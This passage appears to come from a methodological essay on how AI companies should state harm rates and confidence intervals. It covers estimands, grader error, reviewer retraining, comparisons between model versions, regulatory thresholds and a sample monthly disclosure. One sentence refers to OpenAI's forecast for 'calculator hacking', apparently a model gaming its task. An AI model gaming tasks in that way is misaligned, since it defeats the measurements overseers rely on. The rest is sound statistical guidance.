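Reported harm rates depend on how reviewers label content. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% because Meta had changed how it trains reviewers and organises their work. The middle of the range moved by about 0.035 percentage points, while the ranges are only 0.01 and 0.02 points wide. An interval for sampling error doesn't account for this kind of shift.

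Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) also includes "enforcement precision", a measure of how accurately Meta enforces its rules. It averages about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Readers can't use it to correct a prevalence estimate from a random sample of views, because it concerns content that Meta acted against.

A new definition of harm can also change a harm rate. YouTube tightened its rules on online gambling in early 2025, and its violative view rate rose slightly as a result, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. Harm rates from different periods are comparable only if the definition and the grader stay the same, or if the company relabels an old sample under the new rules.

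### Should the estimand decide the interval?

The main reason to start with the estimand is that an interval can't be right or wrong without a target quantity. If a company grades all of a month's outputs and reports the harm rate with no margin of error, the rate may be correct for that month, but readers could take it as a forecast.

Stating the target also lets other people check the interval. They can check an interval for last month's rate by grading the remaining conversations, and one for next month's rate by measuring it when the month is over. OpenAI repeats its measurements after release to make this kind of check. Nobody can observe the underlying rate p directly, so a report that gives an interval for p should also state the assumptions behind it.

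A company that doesn't state its target can also choose whichever interval looks best. If it has graded every conversation for two versions of a model, it could apply the finite population correction and present even a tiny difference between them as certain. Elliott and colleagues warned of this problem in hospital ratings.

The main counterargument is that the distinction hardly changes the interval when a company samples only a tiny share of its traffic, as OpenAI and YouTube probably do. If the two intervals are the same after rounding, explaining superpopulations does little to help the reader.

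Other errors are also often larger. Retraining reviewers raised Instagram's measured rate by about half, and faults in the simulation made OpenAI's forecast for calculator hacking 21 times too low. A company with limited time would help its readers more by checking its labels than by choosing between two nearly identical formulas. A precise interval may even mislead readers who take it for the total uncertainty.

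These objections are convincing about the finite population correction but less so about the estimand in general. Changing use causes error only if the reader wants to know about a different period, and a false flag is an error only if the reader wants to know about actual harm rather than what the grader flagged. A company has to know which quantity it is estimating before it can decide that either of these matters more than sampling error.

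Even when the sampling fraction is small, one month's harm rate and the long-run rate are different estimands, because the rate varies from week to week. The sources of error included in the interval should therefore depend on the estimand, and the largest of them should get the most work.

### Which interval fits which claim?

Companies use harm rates for several kinds of claim. The table shows what an interval for each kind should cover. Its figures come from the month of one million conversations and, for now, assume a perfect grader.

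| Claim | Quantity to cover | What to treat as random | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There were about 200 incidents last month" | K | The selection of conversations | 149 to 264 from a 20% sample; exactly 200 after full grading |
| "The new version is safer" | Difference or ratio of underlying rates | Users and their conversations, plus weeks if the versions ran at different times | Depends on how the company compared them |
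| "Next month's rate will be about 20 per 100,000" | Next month's K/N | Last month's weeks and next month's | About 0 to 40 per 100,000 |
| "The rate is below the limit" | K/N or p, depending on the rule | Depends on the rule | One-sided upper limit |

When comparing two versions, the study design can matter more than the incident counts. Suppose the old version has 200 incidents in a million conversations and the new version has 150, a difference of 5 per 100,000. If the company randomly assigned users to the two versions during the same four weeks, and conversations are independent, the 95% margin of error is 3.7 per 100,000, so the evidence favours the new version. But if the new version replaced the old one a month later, its lower rate could be due to week-to-week variation. If its weekly rates vary as much as the old version's, the margin is about 15 per 100,000, and the company can't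 conclude that the new version is safer.

A company that has made many forecasts can use its past errors, instead of a formula, to set a range for next month's rate. Half of OpenAI's forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual rate, so a new forecast of 20 per 100,000 could come with a 50% range of 13 to 30. Unlike a binomial interval, this range reflects errors caused by faults in the simulation and changes in use. It is reliable only if the new forecast resembles the old ones. A company that has just changed its method has no relevant record, which is why OpenAI couldn't fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts.

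Thresholds need the most careful wording. Suppose a rule sets a threshold of 22 incidents per 100,000. If it applies to each month separately, a fully graded month with a rate of 20 complies. If it applies to the model's underlying rate, p, the company needs an upper confidence limit for p. The one-sided 95% limit is 22.5 if p is constant and conversations are independent, and about 30 if we allow for variation between weeks. In either case, the company can't show that the model complies, and a regulator couldn't show that it doesn't. The rule should therefore also specify whether the company must prove compliance or the regulator must prove a violation.

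### A sample statement

For a realistic example, we drop the assumption of a perfect grader. The company has graded 20% of March's conversations with the imperfect grader from the previous section. It could write:

> Our model had 1,000,000 conversations in March. We graded a simple random sample of 200,000 of them, and our automated grader flagged 40, or 20 per 100,000. People checked the grader and found that it wrongly flagged 10 of 100,000 harmless conversations and caught 90 of 100 known incidents. After correcting for these errors, we estimate that March had 11 incidents per 100,000 conversations (95% interval: 2 to 21). The interval treats March's conversations as fixed. It allows for chance in our selection of conversations, in the grader's mistakes and in our check of the grader. It does not apply to other months or other versions of the model. The weekly flag counts were 12, 5,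 15 and 8, each from a sample of about 50,000 conversations.

The company should add its definition of an incident and the date it last changed the grader. The weekly counts fit in one sentence and let readers judge whether March was a stable month.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the grader. In the variance units used so far, the selection of conversations contributes 8, the grader's random mistakes 1.1 and the estimate of the false-positive rate 10. After the correction for sensitivity, the 95% margin is about 9.5 per 100,000. The margin for the underlying rate p would be about 9.8 if conversations are independent. The company could therefore change the estimand from K/N to p and publish almost the same interval, but it would have to reword its explanation of what the interval covers.

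Better human checks would reduce the margin much more. If reviewers examined all 40 flags and a random 100,000 of the unflagged conversations in the sample, the margin for March could fall from 9.5 to about 4.3.
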